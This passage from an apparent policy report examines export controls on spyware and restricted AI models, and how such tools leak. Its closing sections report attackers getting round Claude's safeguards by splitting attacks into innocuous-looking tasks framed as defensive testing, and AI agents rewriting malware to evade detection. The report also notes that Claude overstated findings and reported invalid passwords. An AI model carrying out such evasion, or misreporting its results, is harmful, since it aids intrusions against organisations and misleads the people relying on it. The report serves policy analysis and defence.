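Governments must also report their decisions. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the latest totals for surveillance technology. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from an earlier Commission report.

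| Year | Licences granted | Licences refused | Refusals as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 224 | 37 | 14% |
| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

The Commission changed its method for the 2022 figures and warned against close comparison with earlier years. Even excluding 2021, the refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds in two years. Authorities may have become more lenient, or companies may have stopped applying to sell to countries where they expected a refusal. The published totals cannot show which, because they do not break down refusals by destination.

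They also contain little about spyware. Of the 320 applications in 2024, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, which collect calls and data from phone networks, and only 18 were for intrusion software. A government could have refused every spyware application from its companies without changing the EU total much.

In its guidelines, the Commission tells governments to list technologies and destinations separately, so outsiders cannot see which technology went to which country, and without that they can't judge the licensing. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these products that a combined table might identify them. That is plausible when there are only 18 applications for a type of product, but the regulation does not require companies' names.

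Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for the underlying figures. Seven provided them, and several others said they had reported no such exports. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, refused or did not answer.

Even the partial data includes some troubling decisions. Bulgaria authorised exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, after researchers had documented Azerbaijani surveillance of journalists. Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023, and its ministry said it had checked for human rights risks and found none. Yet Rwanda had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. A mandatory human rights check protects nobody if officials can review that record and find no risk.

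In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) described authenticated licensing records, which appear to have been leaked, for Circles, a surveillance company in Bulgaria affiliated with NSO Group. Between 2018 and 2023, Bulgaria licensed Circles' products for export to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The clients included private companies as well as police and intelligence services, so a licence does not guarantee a government customer. Some of these licences predate the 2021 regulation, and none proves that a product was exported. Bulgaria's economy minister said the ministry has "zero tolerance for abuses", while the Commission replied that licensing is solely the member states' responsibility.

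Sellers have legal ways round the controls too. Most sales from one EU country to another need no licence, although several of the governments with documented abuse are in the EU. Phone-extraction tools can also fall outside the definition, which covers products "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Sweden's export authority cited this exception when Human Rights Watch asked about MSAB, a Swedish competitor of Cellebrite. According to trade data, MSAB exported extraction tools to India every year from 2023. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had used them against critics.

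An export can reach a much worse user than the authorities expected. Roberts and colleagues cite the European Parliament's finding that Greece had facilitated an export of Predator, which Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a militia accused of war crimes, then abused.

### Israel's cut from 102 countries to 37

Israel changed its policy more sharply in early November 2021, when its defence ministry cut the list of approved countries for cyber exports from 102 to 37 (Orbach, 2021, *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*). The remaining countries were mostly Western democracies. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco and Mexico were not on the new list.

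Companies could still apply for a special permit to sell to the 65 countries cut from the list, according to a correction to The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries*. Sellers to listed countries were exempt from the first of Israel's two licences, which was needed to begin marketing.

The ministry never published its criteria. It told reporters that it weighs "security, diplomatic and strategic factors", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Min. limits countries Israeli cyber companies can sell to post-NSO*. The 65 dropped countries include Saudi Arabia and Chile, a democracy, and the newspaper noted that the ministry had not said whether there was evidence of abuse by all of them.

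The shorter list still works fairly well as a test of buyers. It leaves out 16 of the 20 governments that forensic findings and other evidence most strongly connect to abuse; Greece, India, Italy and Spain remain on it. But researchers had exposed many of these governments before the ministry drew up the list, which would probably do less well at predicting new abusers.

In December the ministry also tightened the declaration that buyers sign. Buyers must promise to use the products only against terrorism and serious crime, and Janes reported that under the new wording, criticism of the state does not in itself count as terrorism. A government that breaks the promise can lose its licence and have its system shut down, according to DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021). This is use-based control by a state. A state has more power over a customer than a vendor does, but it still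 has to learn of the abuse and want to punish it.

The stricter licensing affected business immediately. Industry sources told Globes that by April 2022 the ministry was issuing almost no permits for countries not on the list and had cancelled some existing ones early. Nemesis, a small competitor of NSO, closed after officials refused to let it sell in South America and Africa.

The number of companies applying to market abroad fell from 18 in 2021 to six in 2022, according to a source in Calcalist's *Is Israeli spyware a dying sector?*. QuaDream, whose product had abilities similar to Pegasus, sold mostly to Arab and African countries. Its staff fell from about 70 to 35 as permits became scarce. In April 2023 Microsoft and Citizen Lab exposed the use of its spyware against journalists and politicians, and the company shut down a week later.

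Calcalist's sources disagree about how much the permits contributed to the closures. One blamed them for several closures, but another said most of the smaller firms had never been very successful and had internal conflicts. QuaDream seems the clearest case of permits contributing to a closure, because it had a successful product and lost its markets before the exposure.

Globes' *Defense Ministry sets sights on ADINT companies* reported that the ministry also barred a company called Rayzone from exporting a newer kind of tool, which tracks people through the advertisements they see. The ministry's export policy may now be loosening in general. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025) announced plans to let companies market unclassified products to many more countries without a licence. The announcement does not mention cyber tools,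 so it is unclear whether the change would affect spyware.

### American blacklists and sanctions

The US government put NSO Group and its competitor Candiru on its Entity List in November 2021, the same month that news of Israel's cut emerged. American companies need a licence to export goods, software or technology to anyone on the list. The listing made it harder for the two vendors to buy American equipment, and made investors and suppliers nervous. It did not freeze their money or bar other governments from buying their products.

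In March 2023 President Biden signed an order that bars federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant risk to American security or that foreign governments have misused, for example to target activists. The order lets agencies buy other spyware and does not apply to state or local police. A vendor with a bad record loses a valuable customer, so vendors that want American business have a reason to choose their customers more carefully.

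The United States took harsher measures against Intellexa, the maker of Predator. It added four Intellexa companies to the Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the US Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and five companies, which froze any assets they had in the United States and forbade Americans to deal with them. Roberts and colleagues point out that these sanctions did not cover five other known Intellexa companies.

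The State Department also restricted visas for people involved in developing or selling spyware and for their immediate families. It had applied the policy to 13 people by April 2024. A year later, Israel Hayom (2025) reported that more and more employees of Israeli hacking companies were losing visas. One executive said his son would miss a planned semester at an American university. Skilled staff can change employers more easily than a vendor can find another country to sell in, so visa restrictions may deter some people whom an export rule would not reach.

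On 30 December 2025 the US Treasury removed Hamou and two others from the Intellexa sanctions, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from the group. Two months later an Athens court convicted Hamou and three others over Predator surveillance. The conviction concerned earlier conduct, so the two decisions do not strictly contradict each other, but the timing weakened the message of the American sanctions.

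The government also returned to Paragon, the vendor of Graphite. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with the company in September 2024, and the White House soon paused it to check whether it complied with Biden's order. The agency lifted the pause at the end of August 2025, after the scandal in Italy had begun. The order lets officials consider whether a vendor has cancelled an offending customer's contract, and Paragon had ended its Italian ones. That might be enough to justify lifting the pause, but outsiders cannot check because the agency did not publish its reasoning.

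### What happened to the vendors

The listings, Israel's cut and several lawsuits came close together, so nobody can say how much damage each did. People in the industry told Calcalist that Israel had tightened its licensing because of American pressure. If so, much of the Entity List's effect was indirect, because it led Israel, which licensed the vendors, to stop approving their sales.

NSO lost much of its value. In January 2021 it was considering a share offering that would have valued it at $2 billion, but it later cut staff and its sales fell. In October 2025 NSO said that an American investment group had put in tens of millions of dollars and taken control. AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, had already bought Paragon in December 2024. American investors now own two of the best-known companies in the spyware trade, which American policy was meant to restrain.

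NSO's number of customers changed much less than the company's value. NSO reported 60 customers in 40 countries in 2021, and 56 customers in 31 countries at the end of 2023. It had apparently left some countries and found or kept several customers in others. No comparable series exists for the whole market, and researchers' totals of buying governments cannot be combined into one because they count different products.

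Some companies avoid restrictions by changing their names or moving. Roberts and colleagues mapped 49 vendors and hundreds of connected investors, suppliers and holding companies in 42 countries. They found that vendors repeatedly change their identities and legal structures, and move parts of the business to more convenient countries. Candiru, for example, changed its registered name four times between 2017 and 2020, most recently to Saito Tech. A blacklist can include old names, but officials have to discover each new company before adding it.

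Israel's stricter licensing also gave staff a reason to leave. Calcalist reported that Candiru lost 12 of its 30 researchers after the blacklisting, mostly to companies abroad. Cyprus and Greece were popular because they were close, and a good vulnerability researcher there could earn up to a million dollars a year. Globes reported that Intellexa, which operated from Greece and other countries, was selling to Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Oman and Saudi Arabia, all countries for which Israel no longer gave permits.

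These moves can make the remaining trade harder to control. Calcalist adds that Israeli vendors build their spyware so that customers cannot use it on targets in Israel or the United States, a restriction that a relocated company might drop. In April 2023 industry sources warned Globes that expertise could pass to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and from there to China and Iran. These sources stood to gain from easier licences, and their claim about China and Iran was a prediction. The movement of researchers to Europe is better documented.

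Licensing is still useful even though companies can relocate. Moving costs money, takes time and may require a company to leave behind technology it developed in Israel, and several firms closed instead. Controls in one country work better if other countries with skilled researchers adopt similar ones, and diplomats have recently tried to arrange this.

### The Pall Mall code

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together to address the trade in hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 governments endorsed its code of practice for states. Under the code, states should set clear legal limits on their own use of these tools, oversee the agencies that use them, control exports, favour responsible vendors when buying and help victims.

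The code is voluntary, so no court can enforce it, governments face no penalty for ignoring it, and those that endorse it do not have to refuse any licence. Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland were among the first to endorse it, despite documented abuse in all four. Israel, where the largest group of vendors is based, was not among the first endorsers.

A voluntary code can still be useful if governments write its terms into their contracts and laws. For instance, a police force that refused an audit could then lose its budget for spyware. Until governments do that, the code is best treated as a statement of what they agree would be good practice.

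### Sales fell, but did abuse?

Refusing a licence reduces abuse only if the buyer would have misused the product and does not obtain a substitute. Licensing records cannot show whether either condition holds. Human Rights Watch found the EU's data too limited to show how far exports contribute to abuse, and Roberts and colleagues did not record how customers used what they bought. No study seems to compare abuse before and after any of these controls.

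Researchers could try to measure the effect of Israel's 2021 cut by comparing the countries it dropped with those that stayed on the list, to see whether confirmed infections fell further in the first group. They would need to examine phones at a similar rate throughout. That would be difficult because Apple began warning spyware victims in the same month as the cut, which brought more cases to light. A rise in confirmed infections after 2021 could therefore mean more abuse or just more warnings.

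Results have been mixed. QuaDream's closure ended support for a product that governments had used against journalists on several continents, so it probably prevented some surveillance, at least until those customers found a replacement. But a Pegasus customer infected the phone of the MEP Stelios Kouloglou 11 months after the United States blacklisted NSO. In December 2025, 21 months after the sanctions on Dilian, Google reported that Intellexa was still acquiring and using new zero-day exploits. Google also warned several hundred people, in countries including Egypt, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, that Predator customers had targeted their accounts.

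The controls probably made spyware harder to sell and buy, and probably prevented some abuse, though how much is unknown. They came too late for people whose governments already had a working system, because refusing a licence does not remove spyware already sold. A provider can switch off hosted AI after selling access to it, as Anthropic did with two models for every customer at once following the American directive of June 2026.

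### Clearview AI after its settlement

The closest case involving an AI product is Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from websites and social media. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software finds other pictures of the same face, often with links that reveal the person's name. Like the spyware vendors, Clearview said it sold to law enforcement.

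In February 2020 BuzzFeed News obtained Clearview AI's client list, which included more than 2,200 organisations in 27 countries. Most were public agencies, but the list also included Macy's, Walmart, Bank of America and the National Basketball Association. Some clients had paid, and others had only used free trials. The New York Times reported that a supermarket owner had used the app to identify a man he saw on a date with his daughter.

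That May, Clearview told a court that it was cancelling its private customers' accounts. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued the company under an Illinois law that requires businesses to get consent before collecting someone's faceprint, the measurements that identify a face. A settlement in May 2022 made much of Clearview's promise enforceable.

| Customer | On the leaked list | After the settlement |
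|---|---|---|
| Shops, banks and other private companies | Yes | Barred from the face database throughout the United States, with narrow exceptions |
| Police and other public agencies in Illinois | Yes | Barred for five years |
| Police and federal agencies elsewhere in the United States | Yes | Allowed |
| Individual officers using free trials without their employer's approval | Yes | Barred |

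The settlement mostly controls which categories of customer Clearview can serve. A shop can no longer use its database to identify everyone who walks in, and a rich man can no longer use it to look up his daughter's companion. Ending unapproved trials also made it harder for an officer to search for people without a supervisor knowing. The gains probably go beyond cutting off Clearview's existing private customers, because a product open to any business could have spread much further.

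However, most of Clearview's known customers kept their access under the limit, so the harms from police use remained. Clearview could keep photographs of people who had never agreed to be in its database. Police outside Illinois could still use Clearview to identify people at a protest, or arrest someone based on a mistaken match.

That happened to Randal Quran Reid in November 2022, six months after the settlement. Police in Georgia arrested him for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, and he spent nearly a week in jail. A sheriff's office in Louisiana had used Clearview's software, which matched a thief on camera to Reid. Keeping private companies out of the database could not have helped him, because the customer was a police agency, but requiring police to find other evidence before they seek an arrest warrant might have.

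## How restricted tools reach people who were never approved

Restricting a tool to approved customers works only while the tool stays with them. Hacking tools have repeatedly reached other people, including exploits built solely for the United States and a few allies. Some leaked through a dishonest employee or a break-in, others through second-hand sales or copying, and often nobody outside the trade knows how a tool got out. Unapproved people have also gained access to restricted AI models. The developer can usually cut off that access once it notices, but not if somebody has taken the model itself.

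### Insiders

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, the division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he took eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. His employer had meant to sell the components only to the US government and select allies.

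Williams signed contracts under which the broker, Operation Zero, paid for the components and then for support. According to Lawfare, the thefts cost his employer $35 million and reportedly earned him $1.3 million. The US Treasury says Operation Zero resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk.

Stricter customer vetting would not have stopped Williams, because he worked for the seller. An ordinary background check might not have either, since he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. A company can require two people to approve any copying of an exploit and can have an outsider review the access records, but such rules are hardest to enforce against the person in charge.

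### Breaches

In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of data stolen from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files included the spyware's source code and working exploits for unpatched flaws. Within days, criminals were using one of the exploits, for Adobe's Flash Player, against ordinary web users.

The most damaging leak came from the NSA, which was not selling its tools. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a Windows exploit the agency had developed. According to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), the exploit enabled two destructive attacks, North Korea's WannaCry and the Russia-linked NotPetya. WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

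In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw used by EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that had not yet become public. Many computer owners had not installed the patch, so EternalBlue still worked on their machines when WannaCry spread in May and NotPetya in June. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools, and an insider may have been responsible. Whether or not one was, a tool that is never sold can still leak if its maker keeps it and uses it.

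### Second-hand equipment

Restricted equipment can also reach unapproved people through resale. In 2019 Forbes reported that used Cellebrite phone-extraction devices were on sale on eBay for as little as $100, compared with about $6,000 new. Cellebrite told customers to return old devices instead of reselling them. One security researcher bought several and found they still held information about the phones their previous owners had searched.

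Resold phone-unlocking devices probably do modest harm, because an old device cannot open most new phones and the buyer needs to have the victim's phone in hand. Resale is also the easiest kind of leak to prevent. A device is of little use to a stranger who buys it at auction if it stops working when its licence expires, as Cellebrite's subscriptions are supposed to ensure.

### Captured and copied exploits

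An exploit has to reach the target's device to work, which gives the target a chance to capture it. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed suspicious traffic on its office Wi-Fi and traced it to spyware on its employees' iPhones. It named the campaign Operation Triangulation and told Apple about the flaws the spyware had used. A hostile intelligence service in the same position could have kept the exploits for its own use.

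Something like this may explain a discovery Google made in 2024. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes attacks on visitors to Mongolian government websites. Google linked the attacks with "moderate confidence" to APT29, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. SC Media quotes Google's finding that the exploits were "identical or strikingly similar" to ones Intellexa and NSO Group had used earlier.

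The three campaigns took place in November 2023, February 2024 and July 2024. The first two used an iPhone flaw that Citizen Lab had linked to Intellexa's Predator spyware in September 2023, TechTarget reported. The third attacked Android phones through the Chrome browser, with exploits previously connected to NSO, according to CyberInsider. Software makers had already fixed the flaws, so the attacks worked only on devices that hadn't been updated.

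How APT29 got the exploits is unknown. It might have captured them from an attack, stolen them from a vendor or bought them from a broker. APT29 and the vendors might also have had the same supplier, in which case the vendors may not have leaked anything. Skilled attackers can also write their own exploit for a flaw once its details are public, so two groups can use the same flaw independently. Google's evidence of a link is stronger than a shared flaw alone, because the code was also similar.

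### Coruna

The best-documented leak of an iPhone hacking tool involves a kit its developers called Coruna. Google's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits that combine into five complete chains. Between them, the chains could take over iPhones running any version of iOS released from September 2019 to December 2023. The victim only had to open a web page containing the kit.

Google saw three groups use the exploit kit during 2025. In February it captured part of the kit, which a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using in highly targeted operations. In the summer it found the same exploits hidden on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and local services. A suspected Russian espionage group was using them to attack only selected iPhone users in a particular place.

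At the end of the year, criminals operating from China put the kit on a very large number of fake websites, mostly about finance, and attacked visitors regardless of location. In one case they used a test version that still contained the developers' internal names, which is how Google learned what the kit was called.

On 22 January 2024, Apple patched the newest of the browser flaws that the kit used to get in. Help Net Security's *Coruna* gives the month of each discovery, which shows how old the patch was at the time of each one.

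| Seen by Google | User | Victims | Time since the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Customer of a surveillance company | Selected individuals | About 13 months |
| July 2025 | Suspected Russian espionage group | Selected visitors to Ukrainian websites | About 18 months |
| December 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Anyone with an old enough iPhone system who opened the fake sites | About 23 months |

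The kit still hit at least 42,000 devices, according to an executive at the phone security company iVerify cited in CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known 'mass' iOS attack* (2026). iVerify sells protection against such attacks, but it also studied the criminals' version of the kit directly. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies in March 2026 to patch three of the flaws.

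The criminals did not need the skill to write such exploits. They took the kit and added their own program, which searched the phone for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing words such as "bank account". Google thought an AI model might have written some of the program's comments. CyberScoop reported that Lookout, a phone security company, also found that somebody had used a language model to customise Coruna. If AI makes a leaked exploit easier to adapt, more of the people who obtain one will be able to use it.

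#### Who built it?

Google established what the kit contained and that three groups used it. It did not name the developer, and it said how the kit passed between the groups was "unclear". It thought the pattern suggested a market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. The groups may not have got the kit in the order Google saw them using it.

The claim that the United States built Coruna is an inference from several kinds of evidence. Rocky Cole, iVerify's co-founder, pointed to the quality of the code and to comments and jokes that reminded him of American defence contractors. Google also noticed that the comments were in native English. This is suggestive, but other countries also have good English speakers and large budgets. Nextgov reported that Cole called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) calls it "very likely"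 in the main text but says "Built by the United States" without qualification in the summary box.

Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) compares the kit's code with that of Operation Triangulation. One of Coruna's five exploits for the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system, is an updated version of one used in Triangulation, and the other four share its framework. In a press release, Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author wrote both sets of exploits, and acknowledged that their use of the same flaws would not have proved this on its own. But the comparison is evidence of a link to the United States only if Triangulation was American. The Russian government says it was, and the NSA has declined to comment.

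The most direct evidence comes from two former L3Harris employees, who told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, treats their account as settling the kit's origin. The former employees knew the company's iPhone tools, but they spoke anonymously and outsiders cannot check their claims. Together, the three kinds of evidence make an American origin likely, but not proven.

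The theory that Williams sold Coruna is much weaker, because the Department of Justice has not identified the tools he stole. He did run the division that supposedly built Coruna, and his thefts began in 2022 and continued for three years, which fits a kit whose newest target dates from December 2023. Even if the theory is right, he might account for only part of the kit, since he admitted taking eight components and Coruna has 23 exploits.

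#### What the delay was worth

Coruna is evidence both for and against restriction. If its origin is American, criminals stole cryptocurrency with a tool meant for a few trusted governments. But Google first saw criminals use it almost two years after the patch, when up-to-date iPhones were immune. If the developers had sold the exploits openly before Apple knew about the flaws, criminals could have attacked up-to-date iPhones too.

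Restriction may therefore have prevented a lot of harm even though it eventually failed. This conclusion is weaker because criminals may have used the kit earlier without being noticed, and because somebody exploited at least some of its flaws before Apple knew about them. An owner would have protected more people by reporting those flaws at once than by keeping the exploits secret.

### DarkSword

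A second kit, DarkSword, spread faster. Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance vendors and suspected state hackers had used this exploit chain since at least November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One of the vendors was the Turkish company PARS Defense. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was using DarkSword by December.

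Google reported DarkSword's six flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple fixed the last of them in a 2026 update. Some of the attacks therefore came before Apple had patched all six. Defenders cannot count on a long delay like Coruna's.

The Russian group used its copy later than other users did, but it did not work on the latest iPhone software that their copies could attack. The group may have had an older copy without updates. That would limit leaked exploits in general, since someone has to keep adapting them as phones change. One way around this is to pay the seller for support as well as for the components, as the broker did under its contracts with Williams.

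iVerify concluded that once a company sells an exploit, "control over the end customer is lost", in a report quoted by PC Gamer's *iOS exploit kit Coruna may have begun life*. That is mostly true of code that the seller hands over. It is less true of Pegasus, because NSO's own system carries out the attack and the customer may never hold the exploit. Keeping the tool on the seller's computers makes it harder to leak, and hosted AI has the same advantage.

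### Unapproved users of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, a small group that met in a private online chat gained access to it. The group got in through a contractor's systems, apparently with some help from a person employed by the contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

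The group said it was curious about unreleased models, and reporters found no sign that it had used Mythos for cyberattacks. But it used the model regularly for two weeks and, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), still had access when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's systems.

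The people involved seem to have done little harm, but that was luck, since a criminal group could have done much more in the same two weeks. The incident also weakens the main argument for hosted access, which is that a developer can cut off unapproved users as soon as it notices them. In this case, they apparently still had access when journalists called. Anthropic has not said publicly whether its monitoring had already flagged them.

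David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Few organisations were approved, but he thought thousands of their employees probably had access. He also said that if a random online group could get in, China already had. His claim about China is a guess, since nobody has published evidence for it.

The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 100 people and about 95% with 3,000. A developer should therefore count the people who can reach a model, including contractors, and not only the organisations on its list. It should also expect some leaks and plan how to find them quickly.

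### Stolen and resold accounts

A person without approval can use an approved customer's account, either by stealing the login or by buying access from someone who has it. Identity checks cannot catch this, because the requests seem to come from the customer who passed them. The developer has to notice that the account is being used differently. Rules such as Anthropic's weekly replacement of keys limit how long a stolen key stays useful.

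Resale can be hard to distinguish from ordinary business. A security company with access to a restricted model may legitimately use it on behalf of hundreds of clients. But if it lets those clients send their own requests, the company is in effect deciding who gets access, in place of the developer. OpenAI bans reselling Daybreak access to prevent this.

A developer that notices a stolen or resold account can close it, but the user keeps whatever they have already obtained. An outsider with a day's access to a strong hacking model might leave with several exploits that will work until people install patches.

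### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers use it legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A competitor can also use it to copy some of a rival model's abilities without getting the weights, by collecting a very large number of that model's answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said services that resell access to Claude had helped. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours stricter controls on China, so it has an interest in making the accusation. Only Anthropic could see all the accounts.

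The campaigns targeted models that Anthropic sold to the public, so they are not evidence that anyone has copied a restricted one. Distillation from the public version should transfer relatively little of a blocked ability, because the safeguards keep most of the relevant answers out of the training data. Copying Mythos's hacking skills would take extensive use of Mythos itself. A few people with a borrowed login probably could not collect enough answers unnoticed, but an approved customer with a large contract might.

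This gives developers a reason to limit how much each approved customer can use a restricted model, as well as what they can use it for. But a usage limit can also restrict legitimate work, because a company that scans millions of lines of its own code makes a very large number of requests too. To distinguish that work from misuse, the developer would have to look at the content of the requests, which it can't do for customers who have negotiated zero data retention.

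A distilled copy is usually weaker than the original, but it lacks the original developer's safeguards and its owner can keep improving it. If the owner publishes the weights, the copied ability becomes available to everyone.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the full model, and the developer has no account to close.

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied and were approved. About a week later, somebody posted the files publicly, in what became the best-known leak of model weights. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies had already spread. LLaMA was not dangerous in the way Mythos is, and Meta has since deliberately published much stronger models. But the leak shows that an approval list can do little to restrict access if every approved person receives a complete copy.

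Developers of hosted models keep the weights on a small number of protected computers, which makes them harder to steal. A thief would also need a lot of expensive hardware to run one of the largest models, a serious obstacle for a criminal gang but not for a major state. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that developers can keep out the most capable states at all. If they are right, secure hosting can still keep a model from terrorists and ordinary criminals, but a restriction meant to keep it from a rival power may fail without anyone finding out.

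Giving a government its own copy of a model adds a risk of theft. The agency's network may be better guarded than the developer's, but thieves now have two places to steal from, and the agency's staff and contractors can reach one of them. The EternalBlue exploit leaked from the NSA, which is better at keeping secrets than most agencies that might ask for a model.

### Getting past the public model's safeguards

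Where the public and vetted customers use the same underlying model, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, an outsider may be able to reach the restricted capabilities by getting around the public version's safeguards, without stealing anything. Anyone who can open an ordinary account can try this.

A separate public model without the dangerous skill would close this route, but it would require more training and might be worse at ordinary programming.

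When an AI developer repairs a safeguard on its own computers, the change applies to every user immediately. This is an important advantage over Apple and Microsoft, whose users have to install updates. Apple fixed the newest of Coruna's browser flaws in January 2024, but criminals were still finding phones without the update in December 2025. However, the AI developer first has to learn that someone has got past the safeguard, and an attacker who has found a reliable way to do so has good reason to keep it secret.

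### Leaked code and leaked AI access compared

The possible leaks differ most in what the seller can do afterwards.

| What leaked | Can the seller withdraw it? | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit | No | It fails on each device that installs the patch |
| A used extraction device | Only if its licence can expire | It cannot open most newer phones |
| An account on a hosted model | Yes, once the seller notices | The user keeps any exploits already written |
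| A way past the public safeguards | Yes, for all users at once, after the seller learns of it | The user keeps any exploits already written |
| A distilled copy | No | It is usually weaker than the original |
| A model's weights | No | Running a large model takes expensive hardware |

Leaked access to a hosted model is therefore easier to contain than a leaked exploit, provided that the developer monitors how the model is used. Unapproved use of Mythos lasted two weeks, whereas Google kept finding new users of the Coruna exploit kit over ten months. But Google could study Coruna because the kit left traces on websites and phones. Misuse of an AI account may leave its clearest traces in the developer's logs, so outsiders would have more trouble discovering a leak that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

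Stolen weights would be worse than any single leaked exploit. An exploit becomes useless once defenders patch the flaws it depends on, but a model that finds flaws can then look for new ones. Its value to attackers would decline only as defenders used equal or better models to find and fix the same flaws first.

A government that runs a model on its own closed network has a copy that could be stolen, which is the hardest kind of leak to undo. An expiring licence would stop an honest agency from using its copy after the contract ended, but it might not stop a thief, who would control the computer running the stolen copy and could try to remove the licence check.

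## Whether excluded users find substitutes, and what defenders lose

An attacker who cannot get a restricted model may not need it. Spies and criminals have done a lot of damage with ordinary public models. By November 2026 anyone could download a model that attacked simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had unveiled in June. Restricting the Mythos models therefore gave defenders a lead of roughly five to seven months on this kind of attack. It is less clear what defenders gained from that lead, because Anthropic has published how many flaws its partners found but did not say in its June update how many they had fixed.

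### What spies and criminals do with public models

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators chose a target, and their software split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, which helped the operators pass the work off as defensive testing.

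Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It typically spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. Then a person took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. Most of the tools were open-source programs that any hacker can download.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Still, the targets included major technology companies and government agencies, and a few break-ins at such organisations could be very valuable to an intelligence service.

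Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The clearest state case is Russian espionage, where Anthropic's findings fit public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole emails and software from drone manufacturers. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. The group also had DarkSword, the iPhone exploit chain that had already spread among several vendors and state hackers.

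A Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, is harder to classify. At least two of its members were undergraduates, but it gathered material that matched the Chinese state's intelligence priorities. It had Claude search network equipment software for flaws around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Public models could therefore do at least some of what Anthropic had worried Mythos would do.

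The criminals mostly wanted data to sell or use for extortion. Some were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for threatening to publish what it steals. They broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A politically motivated French-speaking hacktivist ran a similar campaign alone, targeting 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and breaking into at least 14. The hacktivist used stolen API keys to pay for the model.

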